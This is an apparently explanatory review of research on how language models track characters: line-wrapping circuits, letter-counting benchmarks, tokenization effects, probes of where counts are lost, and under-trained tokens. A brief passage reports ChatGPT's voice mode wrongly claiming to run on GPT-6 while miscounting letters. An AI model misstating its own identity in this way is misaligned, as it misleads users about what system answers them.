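The best evidence for similar heads outside Haiku comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) by Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, two of whom also worked on the Haiku study. The three researchers asked the open model Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words and found three attention heads in layer 18 that respond at different distances from the end. The heads' combined output is strongest just before the sentence reaches the target length.

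The same heads also handle lengths that the prompt doesn't state. Dunefsky and colleagues gave Llama two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. The strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters. The researchers replaced the vectors at the closing marks of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters, and Llama then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The closing mark therefore carries the target length, much as a line break carries the line width in Haiku.

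The keys for the target length and the queries for the current position again form curves. In two of the three heads, they match best when the position roughly equals the target, while the third is shifted towards longer targets. Signals from these heads also appeared near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. But Dunefsky and colleagues didn't study line wrapping, and their tasks don't show how a model compares the remaining space with the length of a word.

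*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested line wrapping itself in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three main directions of the character count from layer 5 sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. So Llama uses its character count to wrap lines too, which T-Tech's earlier study had not tested.

A more precise count did not fix the mistakes by itself. Todd and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to bring the count closer to an ideal helix, without directly training the model on line breaks. They measured how many characters away from the correct width the predicted breaks were.

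| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 |
| Trained to match the helix | 7.3 |
| Trained to predict line breaks | 4.6 |
| Original, with the improved helix copied in | 12.9 |

If noise within the helix were the main cause of the errors, copying in the improved version should have removed most of them. The training must also have changed something outside those three directions. That could be the estimate of the line width, because the original model's error was much larger (32.9 characters) when it had seen only one to three earlier lines.

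Two smaller studies give less direct support. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small model to break lines at one fixed width. The curve for the count appeared when the model began to predict breaks accurately, and removing it did increasing damage as training went on. But with only one width, the model doesn't have to read the width from earlier lines. Bassi and Tomar found heads in Qwen3 4B that strongly rearrange the curve for code indentation while keeping the levels in order. The rearrangement was much weaker in the two Gemma 2 models. Their study looked at how heads transform a single curve, not at whether they line up two curves, so these may not be boundary heads.

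### How complete is the account?

The evidence is strongest for the early steps of the calculation. The table lists experiments that changed something inside a model or in its input.

| Step | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | removed and replaced | removed in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Line width | disrupted indirectly with "@@" | target length of strings replaced in Llama 3.1 70B |
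| Characters remaining | removed and replaced | no direct test |
| Length of the next word | no direct test | no direct test |
| Comparison and decision | no direct test | no direct test |

Gurnee and colleagues also didn't measure how well the circuit works alone, a test that García-Carrasco and colleagues ran on the acronym circuit in GPT-2. Without it, we don't know what share of Haiku's line breaks the known heads and latents can explain, and outsiders can't run the test because the model is closed.

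The explanation is incomplete for words made of several tokens. Suppose 12 characters remain and the next word is "interpretability", which Haiku's tokenizer splits into "interpret" and "ability". With the space before it, the first token takes 10 characters and would fit, but the whole word takes 17. The model has to break the line before it writes "interpret", so it needs the length of the whole word. The linear boundary uses only the length of the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that something more must happen in such cases. They also leave open how Haiku handles documents whose line width changes.

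Some of the heads also have other functions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied how one of the heads that measure line width in Haiku behaves on a broad range of text. The head also connects the tokens of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret", and the two parts of a year, such as "776" to "1". These three uses formed separate clusters in the head's internal vectors. When the researchers tried different years, the head attended strongly only within those from 1000 to 1986. A description based on wrapped text can therefore be correct for that task but leave out most of what a head does.

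Gurnee and colleagues regard latents and curves as two descriptions of the same calculation. In terms of latents, a boundary head compares many pairs, such as "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters" with "the current count is 35 to 50", while in terms of curves it performs one rotation. They call the extra detail in the latent description a "complexity tax". But their first attempt, which used probes and patching without latents, made little progress because they didn't yet know which quantities to look for. For example, they had trained probes on a mixture of token position and line width. From the latents, they learned that the count and the width were separate, and that the width was represented only at line breaks. Curves are also practical only for quantities that researchers can identify and measure, such as a number of characters. Gurnee and colleagues relied on latents alone to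 describe the step in which Haiku selects "aluminum" as the next word.

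## Which questions about letters do models get wrong?

Claude 3.5 Haiku can keep a running count of the characters in a line, but models often make mistakes about the letters in a single word, and how often depends on the question. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) asked seven models four questions, using 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection. They told the models to answer with only a number, so the models couldn't spell the word out first. The table numbers positions from 0.

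| Question | Example | Average (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many times does a given letter occur? | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3 | 61.9 | 89.5 |
| How many different letters are there? | "balloon": 5 | 48.0 | 30.6 | 65.5 |
| Where does a given letter first occur? | e in "cheese": 2 | 43.6 | 20.8 | 64.7 |
| Where does a given letter last occur? | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4 | 15.9 | 63.1 |

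GPT-4o scored highest on every question. The other models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral 7B. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the scores are more useful for comparing the questions than for judging current models.

The famous question of how many times a letter occurs is the easiest of the four, but also the easiest to guess. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answered 1 would often be right. Mistral 7B scored 71.7% on this question, but was much less likely to be right when the true count was higher (a correlation of −0.53). *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered 1 most of the time.

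The other questions allow similar shortcuts. Llama 3.1 405B was far more likely to count a word's distinct letters correctly when nearly all its letters were different (0.67), which would be expected if it tended to answer with the word's length. GPT-3.5 found the last position of a letter mainly when the letter was near the end of the word (0.47). Models generally placed the last occurrence too late, and a guess near the end is right when the letter is there.

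Uzan and Pinter also checked whether different models fail on the same items. For counting a letter, the overlap between any two models' errors was negligible, while for the last position most models shared many errors. Much of this difference would arise even without a common cause, because the models get more of the last-position items wrong. If two models err independently and each gets 23% of the items wrong, the average for counting, then both fail on about 13% of the items that either gets wrong. With error rates of 68%, the average for last positions, that share rises to about 51%.

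### Spelling a word and editing it

*CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024), an older benchmark, found the same gap between spelling a word and using its letters that Xiong and colleagues found in Gemma2-9B. It tested open models with 7 to 132 billion parameters, all now outdated. The models were very good at spelling common words and at putting separate letters back together, but much worse at saying whether a word contains a given letter and at inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters.

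Most of these tasks also had a version with words in place of letters, such as deleting a word from a sentence instead of a letter from a word. The models did well on many of the word versions, so they must have understood the instructions. The largest gap was for insertion, where Command-R+ scored 72.8 percentage points lower with letters than with words. It deleted letters correctly in 72% of cases, but the test included only common words.

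Edman and colleagues also asked models which of two words was more similar to a third, either in meaning or in spelling. All but one model chose correctly 76% to 93% of the time on meaning. On spelling, most did no better than guessing, and only Command-R+ and the Llama 3 models did clearly better. A Russian version of the benchmark gave broadly similar results.

The word and letter versions of an editing task also differ in how familiar the correct answers are. A sentence with one word removed is still fairly ordinary text, but a word with an x after every e is a string the model has probably never written. Some of the gap between the two versions may therefore come from a tendency to produce familiar words, which also caused errors in Xiong and colleagues' editing experiment.

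### Is tokenization to blame?

The usual explanation for these failures is that models receive tokens, not letters. Researchers often support this view by citing *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, in which Shin and Kaneko found that most models fail at simple character tasks that people do perfectly. But two other studies from 2024 concluded that tokenization matters little.

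Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, had eight models count each letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o, the best of them, made at least one mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the models did so in more than half. How common a word was had almost no effect. Repeated letters mattered most, as the number of repeats in a word correlated with errors at 0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model, compared with 0.14 to 0.30 for the number of tokens.

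A direct comparison supported this. If a letter occurred exactly twice, the models made about as many errors when both occurrences were in the same token as when they were in different tokens. The models rarely listed letters that weren't in the word, and they usually counted a letter correctly if it occurred once. For letters that occurred two or three times, most wrong answers were too low. Fu and colleagues conclude that models can identify the letters but not count them. The results also fit another explanation they mention, that models tend to answer 0 or 1 because these are the most common counts.

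Some of the effect of word length (a correlation of 0.40 to 0.59) comes from their scoring, which counts a whole word as wrong if one letter is wrong. Longer words usually have more letters to get wrong.

The comparison between one token and two shows only that the way the tokenizer splits a word matters little. It can't show whether receiving tokens instead of letters matters, because all eight models receive tokens, and the letters are hidden from them in both cases.

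Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, came closer to testing this. They gave the model each letter of a word as its own token, either by putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters or by overriding the tokenizer. Neither approach generally helped models count a given letter, and some models did worse. Xu and Ma consider the tokenization explanation refuted.

That conclusion is too strong. A model trained almost entirely on longer tokens has had little practice with words split into letters, so the test doesn't show how well it would count if it had always read letters. Uzan and Pinter raise a similar objection to added separators, which make the input longer and unlike the training text. Xu and Ma partly answer this with another experiment, in which models still judged the sentiment of film reviews well when the text was split into characters. But that task only requires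 the model to recover words from their letters, not to count the letters.

### What the correlations show

Uzan and Pinter left the words unchanged and measured how each model's correctness correlated with properties of the word and its tokens. A negative correlation means the model did worse as the property increased.

| Property | Counting a letter, average | Counting a letter, GPT-4o | Last position, average | Last position, GPT-4o |
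|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Correct answer | −0.31 | −0.34 | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Length of the token containing the letter | – | – | −0.15 | −0.26 |

For counting, the true count and the length of the word matter more than the number of tokens, which agrees with Fu and colleagues. For positions, Uzan and Pinter emphasise the length of the token that contains the letter, and conclude that long tokens obscure where a letter is. In GPT-4o, this length has the strongest correlation on both position questions, but on average across the seven models it has the strongest on neither. The weaker models may be guessing so often that the effect of token length is hard to see.

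Even the correlation of −0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o is right. It also doesn't prove that long tokens cause the errors. Long tokens occur only in long words, and their letters can be further from the token's beginning than those in short tokens. A better test would split the same word into tokens in two ways and ask the model for the same letter each time, although one of the splits would be unusual.

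A correlation near zero can also result from two effects that cancel out. If a tokenizer splits a ten-letter word into five tokens instead of two, each token has fewer letters, which may make its letters easier to identify, but the model has to combine more tokens.

Newer results suggest that both effects exist. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on English words and random strings. Tokens averaged 3.2 characters in the English words and 1.9 in the random strings. Most comparisons showed similar results for the two kinds of input. In 23 of the 25 comparisons with a clear difference, the random strings were easier, even though the models had never seen them. Shorter tokens are a plausible reason, since the words and strings had the same lengths in nearly all the tasks.

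When the models had to give the length of an English word, however, they did worse on words with more tokens. Without written reasoning, they were right for 97.7% of words that were a single token and 46.2% of words with six or more. For example, "Verisimilarly" has 13 letters in three tokens, and Gemma 4 31B answered 14. Larni and colleagues attribute the errors to multi-letter tokens, but words with six tokens are also longer than words with one. The single-token result shows that models can know the length of a multi-letter token very well, as the research on embeddings suggests, so they may have more trouble adding up the lengths of several tokens.

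*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) also gives direct evidence that counting is difficult for models even when no letters are hidden. Seven models received one letter per turn of a conversation and were then asked which of two letters had occurred more often. In the standard version, one letter occurred about 22 times out of 40 and the other 18. When the models had to answer immediately, they did about as well as guessing.

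Xue and colleagues then estimated how much each turn influenced the answer. A correct count gives every letter the same weight, but the direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters. Playing ten games in a row with feedback made this imbalance worse, while the models became more confident. The sequences were much longer than a word, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the error on "strawberry" comes from counting. But it does show that making letters visible isn't enough for a model to count them reliably.

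Tokenization therefore explains some errors better than others. To find or edit a letter, a model needs the letter's position in the token, which probes recover poorly. To count letters, the model also has to add up what it finds, and this step can fail with or without tokenization.

### Why does writing the letters down help?

GPT-4o scored between 82.4% and 92.0% on Xu and Ma's four tasks: counting a letter, finding the length of a word, counting its distinct letters and deciding whether it contains a given string. When asked to reason in writing before answering, it approached 100% on all four. Every other model they tested with written reasoning also improved. The specialised coding models they tested did poorly when asked in plain language but solved the tasks when told to write a Python program.

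Written reasoning splits the problem into steps that a model can do well. It first spells the word, which turns hidden letters into separate tokens, and then goes through them with a running total. For the r's in "strawberry", the total after each letter is:

s 0, t 0, r 1, a 1, w 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3

At each step, the model only has to compare one letter with r and, if they match, add 1 to the total already in the text. The last total is the answer.

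A model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 video in which ChatGPT's voice mode said that "seventeen" contains three e's. It spelled the word correctly, with all four e's, but didn't keep a running count aloud and still gave the count as three.

Xue and colleagues observed models keeping a running count in their written reasoning. With this reasoning, the models did better at every sequence length, and all the letters had nearly equal influence on the answer. The models typically copied out the letters and counted them, and some went through the sequence again to check. When they gave the final answer, they still attended little to the letters in the middle of the original sequence, but they did attend to the counts they had written. The reasoning grew longer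 as the number of letters increased.

Reasoning doesn't help on every task. Larni and colleagues compared two models with their reasoning mode on and off. For Gemma 4 31B it made almost no difference on the four easiest tasks, where there was little left to gain. Qwen3.6-27B had to recognise palindromes, which read the same in both directions:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning on (%) |
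|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| 1 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 88.6 |

With four examples, turning on the reasoning mode mainly made the model miss more real palindromes. It recognised 77% of them, compared with 91% with reasoning off. The examples may be part of the problem, since reasoning helped without them. Larni and colleagues also point out that the reasoning switch changes other things, such as the prompt's format, so the written steps may not have caused the drop.

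### Can current models count the r's in "strawberry"?

By November 2025, leading models answered the original question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to find variants that the models got wrong. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini each failed on at least one. The variants included made-up words and misspellings, and an extra r in "strawberry" and a stray parenthesis were enough to make Gemini fail. Misspelled words test more than counting, because models learn to overlook typing errors. A model that answers 3 for "strawberrry" may have read the word as "strawberry" and counted its r's correctly.

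On April 28, 2026, the official ChatGPT account on X announced that ChatGPT could finally count the r's in "strawberry". Users immediately tried "cranberry", which also has three r's and ends in "berry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple* (2026) reports that one user got the answer 1. In the magazine's own test, GPT-5.5 answered 2 for "cranberry" but got "strawberry" right.

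Correctly answering how many r's are in "strawberry" is weak evidence that a model can count letters. The question and its answer have been widely repeated online since 2024, so a model can learn that 3 follows this question without using any letters. Rabe and colleagues also present examples from January 2026 as evidence that companies trained their models on this question specifically.

Such training may not carry over to other questions. When Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 to count how often a given letter appears in a word, its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at counting the different letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, although both tasks depend on the same spellings. A fair test would use words that people haven't discussed online, and each correct answer would appear equally often.

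The video about "seventeen" is not evidence about the best models of 2026 either. The voice mode said it was running on GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee explained that it used an older model, GPT-Live-1. According to Landymore, that model can pass questions to a stronger one but hadn't done so. The answer a user gets can therefore depend on which model responds and whether it reasons first.

The systematic tests from 2026 mostly cover small and medium-sized open models. Larni and colleagues' study from October is the most recent. It doesn't include counting how often a letter occurs, but it covers several related tasks. The table gives results with four worked examples in the prompt, for English and random text combined.

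| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Does the string contain a given letter? | 99.4% for DeepSeek-R1-32B |
| How long is the string? | 95.8% for Qwen3.5-27B, 69.8% for Qwen3.5-2B |
| How many single-letter edits turn one string into another? | 89.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, at most 43.0% for the others |
| Which text lies between two given character positions in a document? | 6.75% for GPT-OSS-20B, at most 0.5% for the others |

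The last task uses documents of 200 to 500 words, so the model must count hundreds or thousands of characters without an error. One line of code can do this, and Larni and colleagues recommend leaving such tasks to programs.

For the strongest closed models of late 2026, there seem to be only isolated examples. These models should have little trouble with ordinary words when they can write out their reasoning or use a programming tool, since GPT-4o already managed that in 2024. It is unclear how often they are right when they have to answer immediately.

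## Where inside the model is a letter count lost?

To count the p's in "apple", a model has to find the letters in the word's tokens, add up the p's, move the total to the position where it writes the answer, and turn it into a digit. An error at any of these steps can produce the same wrong answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, by Ayan Datta and colleagues, traces the error mainly to the end of this process. In their account, models often compute the right count, but a few parts of the last layers then suppress it.

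Datta and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". They took the most probable next token as the answer, so the models couldn't spell the word first. The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, so the scores of about 33% mentioned earlier are no better than guessing. Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Qwen2.5-3B answered 1 nearly every time, which is also right a third of the time on this test. Most instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests, alternated between 1 and 2 and reached about 40%.

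### Probes at three positions

The researchers trained linear probes for each letter to predict how often it occurs, and tested them only on tokens or words absent from the training data.

| Position of the probe | What it predicts | Accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | count in that token | over 90% in the first layers |
| Last token of the word | count in the whole word | over 80% |
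| Last token of the prompt | count in the whole word | under 80% in every layer |

Accuracy drops between the word and the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. Datta and colleagues interpret this as a moderate loss of information along the way. They also report that the count is readable whether or not the model answers correctly, but don't give separate figures for the two cases. The overall numbers roughly support this claim. If a probe is right for 80% of words and the model is wrong for 67%, both must be true of at least 47% of words, which is 70% of the model's errors.

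However, the probes' scores are hard to compare with the models' 33%. The researchers collected 1,000 words for each count and stopped at the first count with too few words. A probe for a rare letter may therefore choose only between 0 and 1, so guessing would be right half the time, while a probe for e has more options. The researchers also didn't match word lengths, so the length effect that Sato and Sasano measured may inflate the scores.

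Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks with random labels, arguing that testing a simple linear probe on unseen words already rules out memorisation. This is a good argument against memorisation, but the probe might still be doing the counting. If a vector encodes "r in third place" and "r in fourth place" along separate directions, a linear probe can add the two and predict a count of 2, even if the model never adds them.

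### What happens in the last layers

The study measures a model's preference in two ways. The logit difference compares the score of the correct digit with the average score of the two strongest wrong answers, which are usually the other two digits:

Δ = L(correct) − [L(wrong₁) + L(wrong₂)] / 2

The probability gap compares the model's final answer with the correct one:

Δₚ = P(model's answer) − P(correct)

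Suppose the correct answer is 2 and the scores are 4 for "2", 5 for "1" and 1 for "3". Then Δ is 4 − 3 = 1, which is positive even though the model answers 1. If no other token has any probability, Δₚ is about 0.46.

The researchers used the logit lens to follow Δₚ through the layers, averaging over about 100 wrong answers. Δₚ rose towards the final layers. In the last layer, the probability of the model's usual kind of answer increased by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows how many points of suppression they attribute to individual parts of the model.

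| Part of the network | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 | about 0 |
| Attention heads in the last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

For Qwen's last layer, the parts add up to 17 points rather than 30, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed a similar pattern.

### Is the correct answer suppressed?

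A rise in Δₚ is weak evidence of suppression. The measurements cover only wrong answers, for which the final gap is positive by definition. If early layers give every digit a low probability, the gap starts near zero and has to rise at some layer, so the only finding is that it rises late.

Δₚ may rise late simply because the model starts to favour digits late. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked models to count repeated words. In Llama 3.2 1B, the logit lens showed no preference for any number before layer 13 of 16. The invented example below shows how this can affect Δₚ when the correct answer is 2.

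| | Earlier layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "1" | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "2" | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Δₚ | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Score of "2" minus score of "1" | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The gap grows by 29 points even though "1" is twice as likely as "2" in both layers and the probability of the correct answer rises. Datta and colleagues chose Δₚ because probabilities are easier to interpret, and they acknowledge that it combines a rise in the wrong answer's probability with a fall in the right answer's. Tracking Δ through the same layers would separate the two cases, because Δ ignores changes that affect all the digits equally.

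The logit lens can also miss a count that is present in the middle layers. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) had Qwen3-8B count the animals mentioned in a passage and examined the average vector at the positions of the counted words. A linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.997, but the logit lens gave the correct number in at most 23.4% of cases. A low logit-lens probability for the correct number in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the count there.

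The habit of answering 1 suggests a simpler explanation. Datta and colleagues describe it as a learned preference for low counts, probably from text in which most letters occur only once in a word, and they think it overrides the correct count. But if the count never reaches the answer position in a usable form, there is nothing to override, and the preference alone determines the answer. Prompts whose correct answer is 1 could distinguish these explanations. A default answer of 1 would raise the probability of "1" on those prompts too, whereas a component that suppresses correct answers would lower it. Llama 3.2 3B has no such default, but the late effect is also much smaller in that model.

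### What activation patching adds

To find which parts of the model carry the count, the researchers used activation patching between prompts that differ in the word ("apple" and "ada"), the letter, or both, and measured the effect on Δ.

Starting in the middle layers, information moved from the word and the letter to later positions, but no attention head specialised in carrying it. Effects of less than 5% were scattered over many layers, and even the heads with the largest effects had no recognisable attention pattern. Datta and colleagues conclude that many heads each carry part of the information. GPT-2's acronym circuit needs only eight heads, but in that task the tokenizer has already separated the letters.

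This experiment doesn't show how counts get lost, because it includes only prompts on which Δ was positive in the original run, meaning the model scored the correct digit above the average of the competing digits. For Qwen2.5-3B, most of these prompts probably had the answer 1.

One head in that model had a negative effect of 10–15%, which the study presents as support for suppression in the final layer. But the head is in layer 32, and Venkatesh reports that the instruction-tuned version has 36 layers. The averaging method also favours extreme results, because it weights each score by its absolute value. For example, nine scores of +1% and one of −50% have an ordinary average of −4%, but a weighted average of −42%.

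The direct test would be to switch off the late MLPs on prompts the model gets wrong and see whether the correct answer appears. Datta and colleagues didn't run this test, and they acknowledge that their methods don't give a complete causal picture.

### Counting whole words

Venkatesh ran this test on a task that doesn't require knowing what is inside a token. The prompt repeats "apple", a single token, and asks how often it appears. With ten repetitions, Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. In both models, a late MLP wrote the wrong number. The table shows the results when Venkatesh set that MLP's output to zero in the 1B model and replaced it in the 3B model with the MLP's average output on lists of different words.

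| Correct count | 1B, unchanged | 1B, MLP output set to zero | 3B, MLP output replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

In the 1B model, the change corrected no errors and made the one correct answer wrong. Before this MLP, the logit lens gave 12 for every list of 8 to 15 words that Venkatesh tested, so the MLP replaced one fixed number with another. In the 3B model, all six answers were within one of the correct count after the change. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a late component can hide a nearly correct count. But when Venkatesh set the same MLP's output to zero instead, only the answer for eight was right.

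His probes had R² values of 0.95 or more at the layers that determine the wrong answer. However, he trained them on only 13 prompts, one for each count from 3 to 15. Each extra "apple" also made the prompt one token longer, so a probe could predict the count from the prompt's length.

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) used more data, asking seven models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15 words. When a model answered incorrectly, a linear probe still found the true count in 85–96% of cases, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. But the common English words in the paper's examples are again each a single token for Qwen, so the list's length in tokens could contribute to the probe's accuracy here too.

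Two other studies varied count and length separately. Garcia added other animals to the passages and varied the passages' length. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) mixed the items to be counted with distractors and tested six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Probes could read both count and length, along nearly perpendicular directions, so length can't account for all the probes' success. The probe gave the exact count more often than the model did in three of the six models, but had no advantage on exact counts in the other three.

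### Does the model use the count that a probe finds?

Dai and Fan also tried to change the count, using long sequences of identical items, which models typically count correctly up to some limit and then suddenly get wrong. They shifted the vector at the last token of the prompt along the direction that the probe reads, but this almost never changed the answer in any of the six models. Shifting the count at all the item positions from the middle layers onwards changed the answer in three of the models, by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift.

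The count that a probe reads at the end of the prompt may therefore be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Copying the whole final-layer vector from another prompt did transfer that prompt's answer, so the answer is in the vector, but not along the direction the probe uses. If letter counts behave the same way, Datta and colleagues' end-of-prompt probes don't show that the model had a correct answer ready.

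Dai and Fan found no exact count anywhere in the model once the true count passed the model's limit. The probe's prediction still rose with the true count in the early layers, though more slowly than below the limit, and it fell at the last layer. The errors past the limit therefore can't come only from a failure to express a correct count.

Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, also attribute the loss to the counting itself. They argue that a model counts across its layers and becomes less precise as totals grow, because it has a fixed number of layers. This could explain errors on long lists but probably not errors in counting letters, since a letter rarely appears more than three times in a word.

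### Moving the count or turning it into a digit?

Researchers often distinguish routing failures, in which the count doesn't reach the place where the model would use it, from readout failures, in which it arrives but doesn't produce the right digit. Datta and colleagues describe both, with the count partly lost between the word and the end of the prompt and then suppressed. Venkatesh calls his case a routing failure, but by the definitions used here it is closer to a readout failure, because his probes find the count at the final position.

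Garcia gives the most detailed account of readout. A digit's score is the inner product of its row in the output matrix with the final vector. Suppose a vector contains the count n along a direction c. One way to make the right digit win is to give digit k the score:

kn − k²/2

For n = 3, this gives 4 for "2", 4.5 for "3" and 4 for "4". The row for each higher digit would need more of c. But in Qwen3-8B, the count directions that the probes found were almost perpendicular to the digit rows. Their average cosine similarity was at most 0.032 in any layer, compared with about 0.013 for random directions and 0.1 for information that the model does output.

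Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues report the same geometry in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*. A small correction to the output matrix improved single-digit counting by up to 80% across six models.

Garcia retrained only the output matrix's rows for the digits 1 to 9. With answers limited to those digits, accuracy at counting characters rose from 49.3% to 98.0%. A separate probe reached 96.8%. The retrained rows are also a linear probe on the final vector, so their success confirms that the vector contains the count, as the other probe had shown, but doesn't explain why the original rows fail.

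The near-perpendicular directions may not explain the loss either. On counting questions in ordinary prose, Qwen3-8B chose the right digit 88.7% of the time, even though the average cosine similarity was only 0.015. Garcia sees this as further evidence of a bottleneck because decoding with a probe raised accuracy to 96.3%. But if a model can usually answer correctly despite this geometry, the geometry alone can't cause the failures, and the correct digit must reach the output along some other direction.

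Garcia's other repairs suggest that routing matters too. After Garcia retrained the nine rows to count animals, the model still got 0% right when it could write freely. Training small additions to the attention weights instead gave 83.1% accuracy on a mixture of tasks, but only 51.2% on characters. In a single run on animals, additions to the MLPs reached 96%, even though the logit lens still ranked the correct digit below thousands of other tokens. Training at several places in the network can improve counting, so a successful repair doesn't show where the original fault was.

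### One cause or several?

Ait Hou and colleagues gave all seven models the same lists, but the errors differed between models. Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd numbers with even ones, while Llama 3.1 70B usually counted too low and OLMo 2 32B favoured a few medium-sized numbers.

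Models that make the same error don't necessarily share the mechanism behind it. Reversing the output of a late MLP and halving its strength corrected 20–25% of the errors on odd-length lists in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma. On a wider set of prompts, the change corrected 84 of Qwen's wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong, so the MLP also contributes to correct answers.

The format of the list also affects counting. Putting commas between the repeated words let Llama 3.2 3B count them correctly but didn't help the 1B model. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that models use separators as shortcuts for tracking the number of items, which may explain why commas can help. When Ait Hou and colleagues had models list the items before giving the total, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B were right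 at least 98% of the time.

These studies make it likely that some models fail to output counts they partly possess, but not that one late component causes every counting error. Most of them also leave out the first step of counting letters, which is finding them inside a token. When Acharya and colleagues asked for the letter at a given position in a word, the models' answers were about as accurate as the probes, so that task showed no gap between internal knowledge and output. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count affects when it breaks a line, which doesn't require turning the count into a digit.

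## How do models spell tokens they were hardly trained on?

If a model learns each token's spelling from the surrounding text, it should be unable to spell a token that almost never appeared in its training data. Researchers can test this because most vocabularies contain some of these under-trained tokens.

### How a token misses its training

Developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text, then train the model on another, usually much larger one. A string that is frequent in the first collection gets its own token even if it rarely appears in the second.

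Sometimes a single document is enough to add a token to a tokenizer's vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced odd tokens in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a programming model whose tokenizer data is public. "Ostschwizertütsch", which relates to a Swiss German dialect, came from one file of solutions to a Wordle game. Several other long tokens came from one document that repeats a string of placeholder Latin to show how long a variable name can be in Java.

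BPE also leaves rarely used entries in the vocabulary. GPT-2's tokenizer created the entry " TheNitrome" as a step toward " TheNitromeFan", a user name. Whenever the full name occurs, the tokenizer uses the longer entry, so the model almost never receives the shorter one.

### The wrong words for " SolidGoldMagikarp"

The best-known under-trained tokens are " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " davidjl", both in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. They come from usernames on a Reddit forum where members count upwards together, post by post. Willison notes in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string “ davidjl”* that the user davidjl123 posted there 163,477 times. Posts from the forum were apparently common in the text used to build the tokenizer but not in the text OpenAI later used to train the models.

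In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that a set of such tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave strangely. Asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT and one GPT-3 model reliably answered "distribute", and a slightly older GPT-3 model answered "disperse", according to the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023). Asked to repeat " davidjl", GPT-3.5 answered "justice". GPT-4 has a different vocabulary that also includes " davidjl", and it answered "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

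*Adam Scherlis's Shortform* offers a guess about "distribute". Training normally keeps the vectors of different tokens apart, because confusing them leads to bad predictions. There is little pressure to do this for a very rare token, so its vector may stay close to that of an unrelated word, which the model then writes instead. This explanation fits "distribute" better than "JDL", which isn't an ordinary word. All three letters of "JDL" occur in " davidjl", so GPT-4 may have had some information about that token's letters.

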